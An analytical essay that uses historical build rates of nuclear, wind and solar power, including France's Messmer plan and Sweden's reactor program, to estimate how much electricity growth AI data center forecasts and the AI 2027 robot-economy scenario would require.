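# Historical build rates of power generation as a bound on energy growth in AI scenarios

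## Measuring how fast a power system grows

A power system is the set of power plants, transmission lines and local wires that supplies a country or region with electricity. Most power systems grow by a few percent a year, and some in rich countries have hardly grown for a decade or more. Some AI forecasters think that once AI can do most of the work that people do, the economy could grow many times faster than any economy has, and the electricity supply would have to grow with it. Can we use the fastest build-outs of the past to estimate how fast power could grow in such a world?

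France, China and the United States have each built some kind of power plant at remarkable speed. But "fast" can mean several things, and specialists looking at the same decades have ranked the same technologies in opposite orders, so the units need to be settled before build rates are compared.

### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which energy flows, and its unit is the watt. Energy is power multiplied by time. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy that 1,000 GW delivers in one hour. A plant's nameplate capacity is the maximum power it can produce, by its official rating. No plant runs at that level all year: reactors stop for refueling, gas plants idle when demand is low, and solar panels produce nothing at night. The capacity factor is a plant's actual output over a year divided by what it would produce running at nameplate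 capacity all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$$\text{delivered energy} = \text{capacity} \times \text{capacity factor} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}$$

Suppose a country builds 100 GW of solar and 100 GW of nuclear. *Historical diffusion of nuclear, wind and solar power in different national contexts* (Vinichenko, Jewell and Jacobsson, 2023) gives global mean capacity factors of 11% for solar and 79% for nuclear. At those rates, the solar panels would generate about 96 TWh a year and the reactors about 692 TWh, roughly seven times as much. Capacity factors also vary by location. Totals in the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* imply capacity factors near 22% for large American solar plants and 92% for American reactors in 2025, which would raise annual generation to roughly 200 TWh for the solar and 800 TWh for the nuclear.

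An average gigawatt is one gigawatt delivered continuously for a year, or 8.76 TWh. The unit suits data centers because they draw power day and night. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) cites an estimate by the Energy Institute, an industry body, that data centers worldwide used 788 TWh in 2025, which is 90 average gigawatts.

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is about 3,630 average gigawatts. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) counts 10,410 GW of capacity at the end of the same year, so the world's plants produced roughly 35% of what they could have. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate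 energy price shocks* (2026) gives a lower total of 28,600 TWh. It counts consumption, which probably explains most of the gap, because plants use some of their own output and power lines lose some as heat. By EIA's count, the United States generated 4,429 TWh in large plants and 93 TWh from small solar systems. Together that is 516 average gigawatts, about a seventh of the world total.

Because plants also close, growth can be measured by gross additions, the new capacity built in a year, or by net additions, which subtract closures. The two can differ greatly. In 2020 the world's nuclear industry opened 5.521 GW and closed 5.165 GW, a net addition of 0.356 GW. Amory Lovins (2022), a physicist and long-standing critic of nuclear power, compares that net figure with the 278.3 GW of renewables added worldwide in the same year and gets a ratio of 782 to 1. Against gross nuclear additions, the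 ratio would be about 50 to 1. Lovins also adjusts the net ratio for capacity factors, using American averages, which lowers it to about 232 to 1 in delivered energy. All three ratios are correct, but gross additions measure how fast an industry can build, while net additions measure how much more power people end up with.

### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles after the number of years *T* for which (1 + *g*) raised to the power *T* equals 2. Solving for *T* gives

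$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At low growth rates, the doubling time in years is close to 70 divided by the annual percentage growth. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, Ember's annual survey (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), reports that world electricity demand grew by 2.8% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in 25 years. IRENA's figures show net capacity additions of 693 GW of renewables and 116 GW of everything else, which together increased the world's capacity by 8.4%. At that rate, capacity would double in under nine years.

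The same system in the same year has a doubling time of nine years if measured in gigawatts of capacity and 25 years if measured in terawatt-hours of electricity. The 809 GW of new capacity came with only 849 TWh of extra demand, an average of 97 GW. Most of the new capacity was solar, which has a low capacity factor. Plants that opened late in the year had little time to generate, and fossil generation fell slightly.

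Growth percentages for a single source also need careful interpretation. Solar output rose by 30% in 2025, and Fulghum and colleagues put its average growth over ten years at 27%, which doubles output every 2.9 years. But solar still supplies less than a tenth of the world's electricity, so its 30% rise increased the total by about 2%. High percentages are hard to sustain as the base grows. The IEA expects solar to add around 600 TWh in 2026 and a similar amount in 2027. Both additions would be very large by any past standard, but solar's growth rate would fall to about 22% and then 18%.

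### Learning rates

Cost affects speed because cheap plants attract buyers. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. If a unit costs *C*₀ when cumulative production is *x*₀, then at cumulative production *x* it costs

$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

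Suppose a hypothetical generator has a learning rate of 20%, so *b* is about 0.32, and costs one dollar per watt when its makers have produced 1 GW in total. It will cost 80 cents per watt at 2 GW, 64 cents at 4 GW and 51 cents at 8 GW. The formula depends on cumulative production, not on time. If cumulative production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and if it doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year. A scenario with much faster growth therefore also has faster cost declines, provided that the pattern holds that far outside the range of the data.

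Costs don't always fall with experience. When *b* is below zero, they rise, which economists call negative learning. The University of Sussex's *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research* (2020) contrasts the falling costs of wind and solar with the experience of French nuclear power. Falling costs also don't guarantee the fastest growth. Vinichenko and colleagues point out that, relative to the size of the grid, nuclear power in the 1980s grew faster than renewables do today, even though its costs had fallen far less.

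### The dispute over yardsticks

Analysts measure a power system's growth in four main ways: capacity added per year, output added per year, output added per person, and percentage growth of the whole system. In 2025, the world added 809 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and 849 terawatt-hours (TWh) of annual output. The added output was about 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person, and the whole system grew by 2.8%.

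A long argument about nuclear and renewable power shows how much the choice of measure matters. *China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power* (Cao, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a policy article in *Science*, ranked countries by the low-carbon electricity they had added per person per year. National nuclear programs came out ahead. Lovins, who co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), a research group that favors efficiency and renewables, objected in a letter to *Science*. Cao, Cohen and colleagues replied that December in *Nuclear power* (2016).

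Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues made the full objection in *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power* (2018). They argued that a per-person measure may suit comparisons between countries but not between technologies, because the result depends on how many people live where the plants are. They wrote that, in absolute terms, renewables add output worldwide faster than nuclear power does or ever has. They also accused their opponents of picking favorable countries. In an interview for Greentech Media's *The war over renewables versus nuclear*, Lovins added that the Cao team's own data for China favored renewables. That seems to be his best point, since within one country the population is the same for both technologies.

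Staffan Qvist, an energy consultant who had co-signed the Cao team's response, accused the RMI paper of cherry-picking in turn. He told Greentech Media that it used an arbitrary 17-year window in which renewables boomed and nuclear construction slowed. He also said that nobody can sensibly compare China, with 1.4 billion people, and France, with 67 million, without some adjustment for size. He found that, for a selection of countries, the paper had presented a decade's generation as one year's, a tenfold error. Titiaan Palazzi, one of the RMI authors, admitted the mistake but said that the main findings stood. That is probably right for the world totals, but the mistake was a bad one for a paper that criticized others for careless metrics.

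Both sides were right that the period matters. The Cao chart averaged wind and solar over 2004 to 2014, when solar had barely started, as Sustainability by Numbers notes in *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*. Nuclear rates also depend on the period, as Qvist's own earlier work shows. In *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, Qvist and Brook (2015) calculated how much nuclear output Sweden added per person per year. The result was 322 kWh from the start of research in 1962 to the last grid connection in 1986, 652 kWh for the steady stretch from 1975 to 1986, and 1,326 kWh for the single best year, about four times the first figure.

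Vinichenko and colleagues tried a third approach. For each country and technology they fitted S-shaped curves to the data, took the growth rate at the steepest point, and divided it by the country's total electricity supply at the time. (Where growth was still accelerating, they used the average of the latest three years.) The medians across countries look like this:

| Technology | Global mean capacity factor | Fastest growth in capacity (MW per TWh of supply, per year) | Fastest growth in output (% of supply, per year) |
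|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 79% | 3.3 | 2.6% |
| Wind | 22% | 3.6 | 1.1% |
| Solar | 11% | 8.2 | 0.8% |

Solar ranks first by a wide margin in capacity but last in output. According to the study, its result differs from that of Lovins and colleagues because the world's power system was two and a half times smaller in the mid-1980s, so the same number of terawatt-hours was a much larger share of it.

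More recent data show that solar has passed nuclear's global record on this measure. World nuclear growth peaked at 1.4% of supply per year, while solar was at 0.5% and rising in the earlier data. From 2022 to 2025, solar generation grew by an average of about 480 TWh a year, or 1.5% of world supply, based on figures from Fulghum and colleagues, and the 2025 increase alone was 2%. Solar also leads globally per person. Nuclear growth peaked at 40 kWh per person, according to Sustainability by Numbers, whereas solar's 636 TWh increase in 2025 was nearly 80 kWh for each of roughly 8.2 billion people. Among individual countries, though, Sweden and France during their nuclear build-outs were still ahead of every wind and solar build-out in that comparison, which ran to 2023.

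Each measure is the best one for some questions. Gigawatts measure what factories and construction crews produce, so they suit questions about supply chains, such as whether turbine makers can fill their orders or panel makers can expand. They are a poor way to compare technologies, and even for solar alone the total depends on how capacity is defined. Fulghum and colleagues at Ember count 647 GW of solar added in 2025, while IRENA counts 514 GW. Ember uses the direct-current rating of the panels, whereas many official statistics use the lower alternating-current rating of the plant, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

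Terawatt-hours measure how much electricity the new supply produces, but output can jump without new construction. The largest one-year rise on record for any source was coal's 719 TWh in 2021, when existing plants ran more after the pandemic. Weather can also raise output over shorter periods. American generation in August 2026 was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, which EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) attributes mostly to warmer weather. Averages over several years are less distorted by these swings.

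Added output per person measures how hard a society worked at its build-out, which helps in judging whether another country could do the same. China's solar output grew by 336 TWh in 2025, more than half of the world's increase, but that is only about 240 kWh per person, well under half of Sweden's steady nuclear pace. Dividing by economic output instead of population is a stricter test, because rich countries can afford more construction per person. Qvist and Brook found that the world would need 3.2 years to replace its fossil-fueled electricity at Sweden's steady pace per person, but 9.5 years at Sweden's pace per dollar of GDP. The per-person measure is a problem in AI scenarios where machines do the work, because population no longer represents the available workforce.

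To judge whether power can keep up with an economy, the right measure is the percentage growth of the whole power system, since economic growth is also a percentage. A single source can have a high growth rate because it started small. RMI points out that the world's solar capacity grew more than 33-fold from 2007 to 2016, which is over 40% a year, but it started from almost nothing.

### Records and limits

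Record growth rates depended on the demand, money and labor available at the time. A record is the fastest growth anyone could achieve only if the record holders built as fast as they possibly could and nothing important has changed since.

Demand is the easiest of these to overlook. American generation was roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s and then reached new highs, growing 2.8% in 2025, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026). The flat years are weak evidence of how fast Americans could have built, because demand was not growing. Sustainability by Numbers similarly notes that Sweden and France built reactors while demand was climbing quickly, whereas wind and solar in many rich countries have had to displace existing plants because demand was flat.

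Records can still be useful guides. Vinichenko and colleagues tested their method using only data up to 1974 for nuclear, 2005 for wind and 2015 for solar. Growth in Asia, Europe and the world through 2021 did not exceed the range of national rates known at each date, except for a brief period in the 1980s when European nuclear power grew faster. The solar test covered only six years, however. The study found that wind and solar had each added less than 1.1% of supply per year in every system above 1,000 TWh, but in 2025 solar alone added 2% worldwide, in a system more than thirty times that size.

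A record can also make a pace look easier to repeat than it is. Vinichenko and colleagues found the highest growth rates in smaller countries, which they attribute to more uniform conditions and less inertia. Sweden built 12 reactors, and its steady pace, scaled up by GDP, would add about 1,500 TWh of nuclear output worldwide every year. If all countries built at that pace at once, they would need a matching expansion of uranium mines, fuel plants and the giant presses that forge reactor vessels, as Qvist and Brook acknowledge.

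For these reasons, Vinichenko and colleagues do not treat precedent as a hard limit. They argue that growth without precedent may be feasible, but that it takes unprecedented effort or some new cause, and that anyone who projects it should say what the new cause is. In AI scenarios, the new cause is machines that can design, manufacture and build without waiting for human workers. The more growth a scenario assumes, the more these machines would have to accomplish.

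## How much energy growth AI scenarios assume

Many forecasts of AI's electricity use cover only data centers, usually up to about 2030. They range from tens to hundreds of gigawatts, and even the highest is only about a tenth of the electricity the world generates today. Other scenarios describe the world after AGI, meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. In the fastest of these, robots build factories that make more robots, and the physical economy doubles in a year or less.

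Data center growth depends on chip production and tech companies' budgets, while the growth of a robot economy depends on how fast machines can mine, refine and build. A forecaster could therefore be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Data center forecasts to 2030

AI researchers usually forecast data center capacity, the most power a data center can draw, because they start from the number of chips. Energy agencies usually forecast annual consumption.

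EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) takes the chip-based approach. EPRI is a research institute for the electricity industry, and it worked with Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They assumed that AI data centers could draw 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected the total to 2030 in several ways:

| What EPRI extrapolated | Growth per year | World AI capacity, 2030 | US AI capacity, 2030 |
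|---|---|---|---|
| Power needs of installed AI chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Aggressive growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Tech companies' capital spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| The same spending, as Bloomberg Intelligence projected it | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

For the top row, EPRI started from the computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year, so their electricity needs grow by 2.3/1.4, or 1.64-fold. EPRI concluded that American AI capacity could grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. In the bottom row, companies add at least 10 GW every year even though spending barely rises.

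RAND, an American policy research institute, published much higher estimates in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025). It estimated 10.7 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the start of 2025 and projected 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. According to EPRI, RAND also assumed 70% growth a year. But EPRI applied the 70% to total capacity, while RAND seems to have applied it to the amount added each year. If the world adds 10 GW in 2025 and each later addition is 70% larger than the one before, the total reaches about 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030, close to RAND's figures. If chip production does grow by 70% a year, RAND's method is better, because production determines how much capacity companies can add each year.

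EPRI also projected the power needs of the largest single training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Since 2018, the computation in the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. More efficient hardware reduces the power needed by a factor of 1.33 to 1.52 a year, and longer runs reduce it by another 1.1 to 1.2, because they spread the same energy over more days. Taking the middle of each range,

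$$\frac{4.2}{1.42 \times 1.15} \approx 2.6$$

so peak power grows about 2.6-fold a year. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. EPRI expects 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* gives the same range for 2030. These are projections of demand. EPRI did not model limits on power supply, and it doubts whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by then.

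In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast training clusters with about a million GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by 2026, and a cluster drawing 100 GW by about 2030. The blog post *Deep Dive · AI & National Security* says his infrastructure forecasts have been mostly right so far, including gigawatt-scale power at the site. But his 2030 cluster would draw six times the top of EPRI's range.

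The IEA expects slower growth. In April 2025, it forecast that all data centers, including those that don't run AI, would use 945 TWh in 2030, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. A year later, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) projected almost the same total, with consumption rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or from 55 to 108 average gigawatts. It projected that consumption by AI-focused data centers would triple over that period. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that data center power demand would rise by 160% from 2023 to 2030, or about 15% a year, which is almost exactly the IEA's rate.

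The starting point is uncertain, since the Energy Institute's estimate for 2025 is over 60% higher than the IEA's. The IEA expects global electricity demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, with data centers accounting for only about 93 TWh of that, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

### From chips to gigawatts in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips this would take. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents (each the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with about 80 million in use between August and December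 2027.

How much power would 80 million H100-equivalents need? Dean's table of chips gives the peak power that a data center needs for each one:

| Chip | Performance (H100 = 1) | Peak power per chip | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1,000 W | 1,000 W |
| B200 | 2.5 | 1,700 W | 680 W |
| R200 | 6 | about 3,300 W | about 550 W |

If all the chips were H100s, they would need 80 GW, and if all were R200s, 44 GW. The real stock would be a mixture. Dean has 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, needing 29 GW. If the next 40 million are as efficient as the R200, the total is

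$$29\ \text{GW} + 40\ \text{million} \times 550\ \text{W} = 51\ \text{GW}$$

The same calculation for all 60 million that Dean expects companies to add during 2027 gives 62 GW, which matches the forecast's total for the end of that year.

These power ratings may be too low. EPRI allows 1,500 watts for an H100, including cooling and other equipment, and close to 2,000 watts for a B200. If later chips exceed Dean's ratings by similar margins, the estimate becomes 60 to 77 GW.

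Running nonstop at full power, 51 GW of data centers would use 1.4% of the world's electricity. Dean puts about five-sixths of AI's power demand in the United States, which would be 42 GW, or 8% of American generation. But data centers seldom run at full power. If they averaged 70% of capacity, the figure EPRI uses, the shares would fall to 1% of world and 6% of American generation.

Dean puts American AI capacity at 50 GW at the end of 2027, about 3.5% of the country's power capacity. This percentage is based on the nameplate capacity of all American plants, about 1,350 GW, so it looks smaller than a share of the power they generate.

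Up to this point, AI 2027 doesn't require unusual growth in the world's power supply. World electricity demand rose by 97 average gigawatts in 2025, more than all of the scenario's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2027. The strain would be in the United States, where AI data centers would need about 19 more average gigawatts during 2027. All American generation grew by about 14 average gigawatts in 2025.

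### How the forecasts have held up

AI capacity has grown faster than the chip-based forecasts of 2025 predicted. The world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race. Dean forecast 15 GW for the end of 2025 and 29 GW for the end of 2026. RAND's method implies about 21 GW by the start of 2026, and EPRI's 10 GW would have grown to 16 or 17 GW by then. From 30 GW, capacity would need to grow only about 27% a year to reach EPRI's 100 GW by the end of 2030.

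Spending has also exceeded expectations. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected a further 75% increase in 2026. EPRI considered two growth rates, 40% and 5%.

The IEA's forecast for AI looks too low by comparison. AI used about 15% of data center electricity in 2024, or 62 TWh. AI-focused data centers used 50% more in 2025, and if their use then tripled by 2030, it would reach about 280 TWh, an average of 32 GW. At 70% utilization, they would need 46 GW of capacity, only about 50% more than the world had at the start of 2026.

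Some of the gap is the difference between capacity and use. Operators fill new data centers with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. The agency also correctly projected the 17% growth in total data center consumption in 2025. But $700 billion of investment buys roughly 19 GW of AI capacity at the prices in EPRI's paper. Unless spending falls sharply or many chips sit idle, AI will probably use much more than 280 TWh in 2030.

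Some of the highest forecasts have come down, however. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate was 435 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 reduces this to about 370 GW by 2031, because chipmakers depend on a limited number of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could make chips needing 390 to 430 GW in total if half of their output went to AI. Chip production limits AI's growth in this forecast, which assumes there will be enough power. The IEA is less sure that there will be, and it thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

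### The robot economy in AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, and in both AI moves into the physical economy in 2028. In the "race" ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Displaced workers move there and build factories while AI gives them instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million robots a month.

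In the "slowdown" ending, the leading AI company starts converting car factories to make robots. American factories make about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of those factories could make 100,000 robots a month. The company projects that it will make a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting vehicles and specialized factory equipment as well as humanoids.

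AI 2027 compares this conversion to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. A footnote puts the scenario's version at about five times the wartime speed. AI 2027 calls this a reasonable guess, on the grounds that a million superintelligent AIs could guide every worker and track every supplier. It also mentions a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the usual time, but discounts it heavily. The wartime comparison seems strongest for the first year or two, because wartime conversion reused existing factories, whereas the scenario's later growth requires new factories, mines and power plants.

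How fast would the robot economy grow after that? AI 2027 gives a doubling time of about a year if the zones were fully self-sufficient, and less than a year because they can trade with the human economy. A footnote adds that robots could also take over equipment from the human economy early on. Elsewhere the authors write that growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. They start from a world economy that doubles every 20 years, so this works out as

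$$\frac{20\ \text{years}}{10^{1.5}} \approx 0.63\ \text{years}$$

or a little under eight months.

Their main evidence for a doubling time of a year is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing some 1.5 million tons in total. They estimate that the factory itself weighs less than a million tons. If a factory can produce more than its own weight in a year, perhaps a robotic economy can copy itself in that time. But this leaves out the steel mills, battery plants, mines and power stations that supply the factory. A self-sufficient economy has to copy those too, so its doubling time would be longer than the factory's. They also suggest that growth could be much faster in the long run, since some insects double in weeks and algae in hours, but they treat this as speculation. They refer readers to the research group Forethought for more on such an industrial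 explosion, meaning rapid compounding growth once machines can build more machines without human labor.

AI 2027 gives no energy figure for its robot economy, so any estimate in gigawatts has to be inferred. It predicts that factories will make "huge quantities" of solar panels, and perhaps fusion plants. In the scenario's "race" ending, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and robots then cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

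The robots themselves would use little power. If each one used half a kilowatt on average, which is only a guess, a year's production of 12 million would use 6 gigawatts. Most of the demand would come from the industry that makes them.

### From doubling times to gigawatts

Suppose that electricity supply has to keep pace with a growing economy. If supply starts at *P* average gigawatts and doubles every *T* years, the amount added in the first year is

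$$P \times (2^{1/T} - 1)$$

World electricity supply in 2025 was about 3,630 average gigawatts. The table applies the formula to three doubling times and compares the results with the rise in demand in 2025, which was 97 average gigawatts. The last column gives the solar capacity needed to deliver the extra power at the global mean capacity factor of 11%.

| Doubling time | Supply after one year | Average GW added in first year | Multiple of 2025 increase | Solar capacity needed |
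|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times today's | 540 | 5.6 | 4,900 GW |
| 1 year | 2 times today's | 3,630 | 37 | 33,000 GW |
| 1 month | 4,096 times today's | 14.9 million | 153,000 | 135 million GW |

The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, a rate that would double demand in about 19 years. Doubling it in five years would require more than seven times as much new solar capacity in the first year as the world installed in 2025. Doubling it in one year would require solar capacity more than three times that of all the world's power plants today.

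A doubling time of one month couldn't last for a year on Earth, because the economy would by then be releasing heat equal to about a twelfth of the sunlight that reaches the planet, whatever the source of the energy. Growth that fast is possible only for a small economy or a short time.

A robot economy would start small, so it wouldn't need these amounts right away. Suppose it uses 1% of the world's electricity, or 36 average gigawatts, at the end of 2028. Doubling that in a year would take another 36 average gigawatts, well within what the world already adds each year. The robot economy would need six or seven doublings to use as much electricity as the whole world does now, which would take until 2035 if it doubled every year and until early 2033 if it doubled every eight months. In AI 2027, robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. For that to happen, the robot economy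 would have to start with much more than 1% of the world's electricity, grow much faster than the stated rate, or use far less energy than its size suggests.

Energy use per unit of output may well fall, which would reduce all of these numbers. If it fell by 20% a year, an economy that doubled every year would need 60% more electricity in the first year, or about 2,180 more average gigawatts instead of 3,630. If the economy doubled every five years, the same improvement would cause electricity use to fall. To offset an annual doubling, energy use per unit of output would have to halve every year.

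For data centers, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, modeled the same tradeoff. They multiplied AI computing in the United States by the energy each computation needs. When they held that energy constant, AI data centers used about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. When efficiency doubled every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use fell to levels the researchers call implausibly low. Their main case assumed that each 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%. Raising this to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%.

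So far, efficiency gains haven't stopped AI's electricity use from growing. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 because people used AI more and gave it harder tasks. EPRI adds that the cost and energy use of chips per computation are falling at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI adds roughly as much power demand as it did a year earlier.

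The IEA also estimated that AI would indirectly raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035 by making the economy grow faster. The estimate is low because the IEA expects most of the extra growth in services and in rich countries, where output needs relatively little energy. It doesn't apply to a robot economy, because an economy that puts most of its output into new mines, smelters and factories would probably use more energy per dollar than today's, at least at first.

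## French nuclear power from 1974 to the 1990s

France had only a few small reactors in the early 1970s, but by 1990 it got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, calls this the most successful expansion of a complex, expensive technology in the recent history of industrialized countries. France built 58 pressurized water reactors, the most common type, with a total capacity of 66 GW. About 50 GW of that joined the grid between 1980 and 1990.

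### How the Messmer plan worked

The 1973 oil crisis set off the build-out, but the main technical decision came in 1970. The CEA, the state's nuclear research agency, wanted France to keep building its own gas-cooled reactors, but the national utility, Électricité de France (EDF), prevailed in its push for larger American ones. By 1973 EDF had ordered six, all to a Westinghouse design.

Oil fueled about 40% of French electricity when its price jumped, and Prime Minister Pierre Messmer then announced that France would order some 13 GW of reactors within two years. Grubler counts six orders in 1974, while Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* counts 16, perhaps because it includes every reactor the government had committed to. In the late 1970s EDF ordered five or six reactors a year.

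EDF was the only customer, and it managed construction itself with thousands of its own engineers. Framatome, the only reactor vendor, built the reactors under a Westinghouse license and had opened two large factories by 1975. EDF ordered identical reactors in bulk and put several on each site, choosing from a list of sites it had already screened. The largest series had 18 reactors on four sites. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that when an engineer proposed an improvement, EDF would "change nothing" right then and would file the idea for the next series.

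A small group of state engineers from the same elite schools held the senior posts in the ministries, EDF and the CEA, and few people outside the group could slow the nuclear program. Public opposition grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded without changing the policy.

Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, gives average construction times, from the start of construction to the first connection to the grid, and estimated costs for each series:

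| Series | Reactors | Size of each | Built | Average construction time | Cost per kW (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 MW | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 MW | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 MW | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

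The 58 French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American ones. But even the quickest French series took over five years per reactor. France added capacity quickly mainly because it built many reactors at once. It ordered five or six a year and each took about five and a half years to build, so around 30 would have been under construction at any time.

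### The peak year

France connected two reactors a year from 1977 to 1979, seven in 1980 and eight in 1981. It then averaged about four a year until 1987 and connected the last 12 between 1988 and 1999. The 1981 peak came seven years after Messmer's announcement.

The eight reactors of 1981 had a capacity of 7.6 GW. The completed fleet of 66 GW generated about 400 TWh a year, a capacity factor of 69%. At the same capacity factor, the eight reactors would generate 46 TWh a year, or roughly 850 kWh for each of France's approximately 54 million people. That is 15% of the electricity France used in 1985, and a larger share of what it used in 1981.

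Nuclear power supplied about 8% of French electricity in 1973, 24% in 1980, 65% in 1985 and 75% in 1990. No country could keep increasing nuclear power's share that quickly for long, because after a few such years there would be little other generation left to replace.

France built power plants very quickly, but its total electricity supply grew much more slowly, at a fairly ordinary rate. Demand rose from about 170 TWh in 1973 to 300 TWh in 1985, or a little under 5% a year, which doubles demand in about 15 years. Over the same period, nuclear output rose by about 200 TWh, 70 TWh more than demand did. Most of the difference replaced oil, and France exported some to neighboring countries.

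### Sweden and a world that builds like it

Sweden added even more nuclear output per person than France. It started building in 1966 and connected its first large reactor in 1972. By 1986, when it connected its last, nuclear power supplied half its electricity. Swedish companies designed nine of the 12 reactors without foreign licenses, although they benefited from earlier American work on the same type of reactor.

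In Sweden, unlike France, much of the new power went to new uses. According to Qvist and Brook, total electricity consumption doubled between 1970 and 1986, or 4.4% a year. Electricity used for heating rose from 4.7 to 25.8 TWh, while the country's oil energy supply fell by 40%. Electricity was partly replacing oil for heating, so even in Sweden the growth in electricity overstates the growth in energy use.

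Qvist and Brook's figure of 9.5 years for replacing the world's fossil-fueled electricity leaves out growing demand and aging reactors. Their main estimate includes both, uses longer periods and adds France. They multiplied the nuclear output that each country had added per year for every $1,000 of GDP, *r*, by world GDP, and divided the result into the amount of electricity to replace, *E*:

$$\text{years needed} = \frac{E}{r \times \text{world GDP}}$$

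For *E*, Qvist and Brook added all fossil-fueled electricity expected in 2015 to the output of existing reactors, which would also need replacing, for a total of 17,700 TWh. Economic growth raises both electricity demand and, by assumption, the speed of construction, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Qvist and Brook added 20% in case electricity demand grew faster than GDP, which brought *E* to 21,300 TWh. World GDP was $63.7 trillion in 2005 dollars.

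| Record | Output added per year, per $1,000 of GDP | Same pace worldwide | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1962–1986 | 12.4 kWh | 790 TWh a year | 27.0 |
| Sweden, 1966–1986 | 14.7 kWh | 940 TWh a year | 22.7 |
| France, 1968–2000 | 8.8 kWh | 560 TWh a year | 38.1 |
| France, 1974–1995 | 11.1 kWh | 710 TWh a year | 30.0 |

Averaging the two rows for each country gives about 25 years at the Swedish pace and 34 at the French.

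The arithmetic is sound, and the choice of periods is cautious, since most include years of planning in which no reactor ran. The weak point is the assumption that GDP measures a country's ability to build reactors. Qvist and Brook used the two best programs in history but did not try to identify what had made them fast. France had a single utility with many nuclear engineers, a vendor with new factories, and a government that faced little opposition, and another country with the same GDP per person may have none of these.

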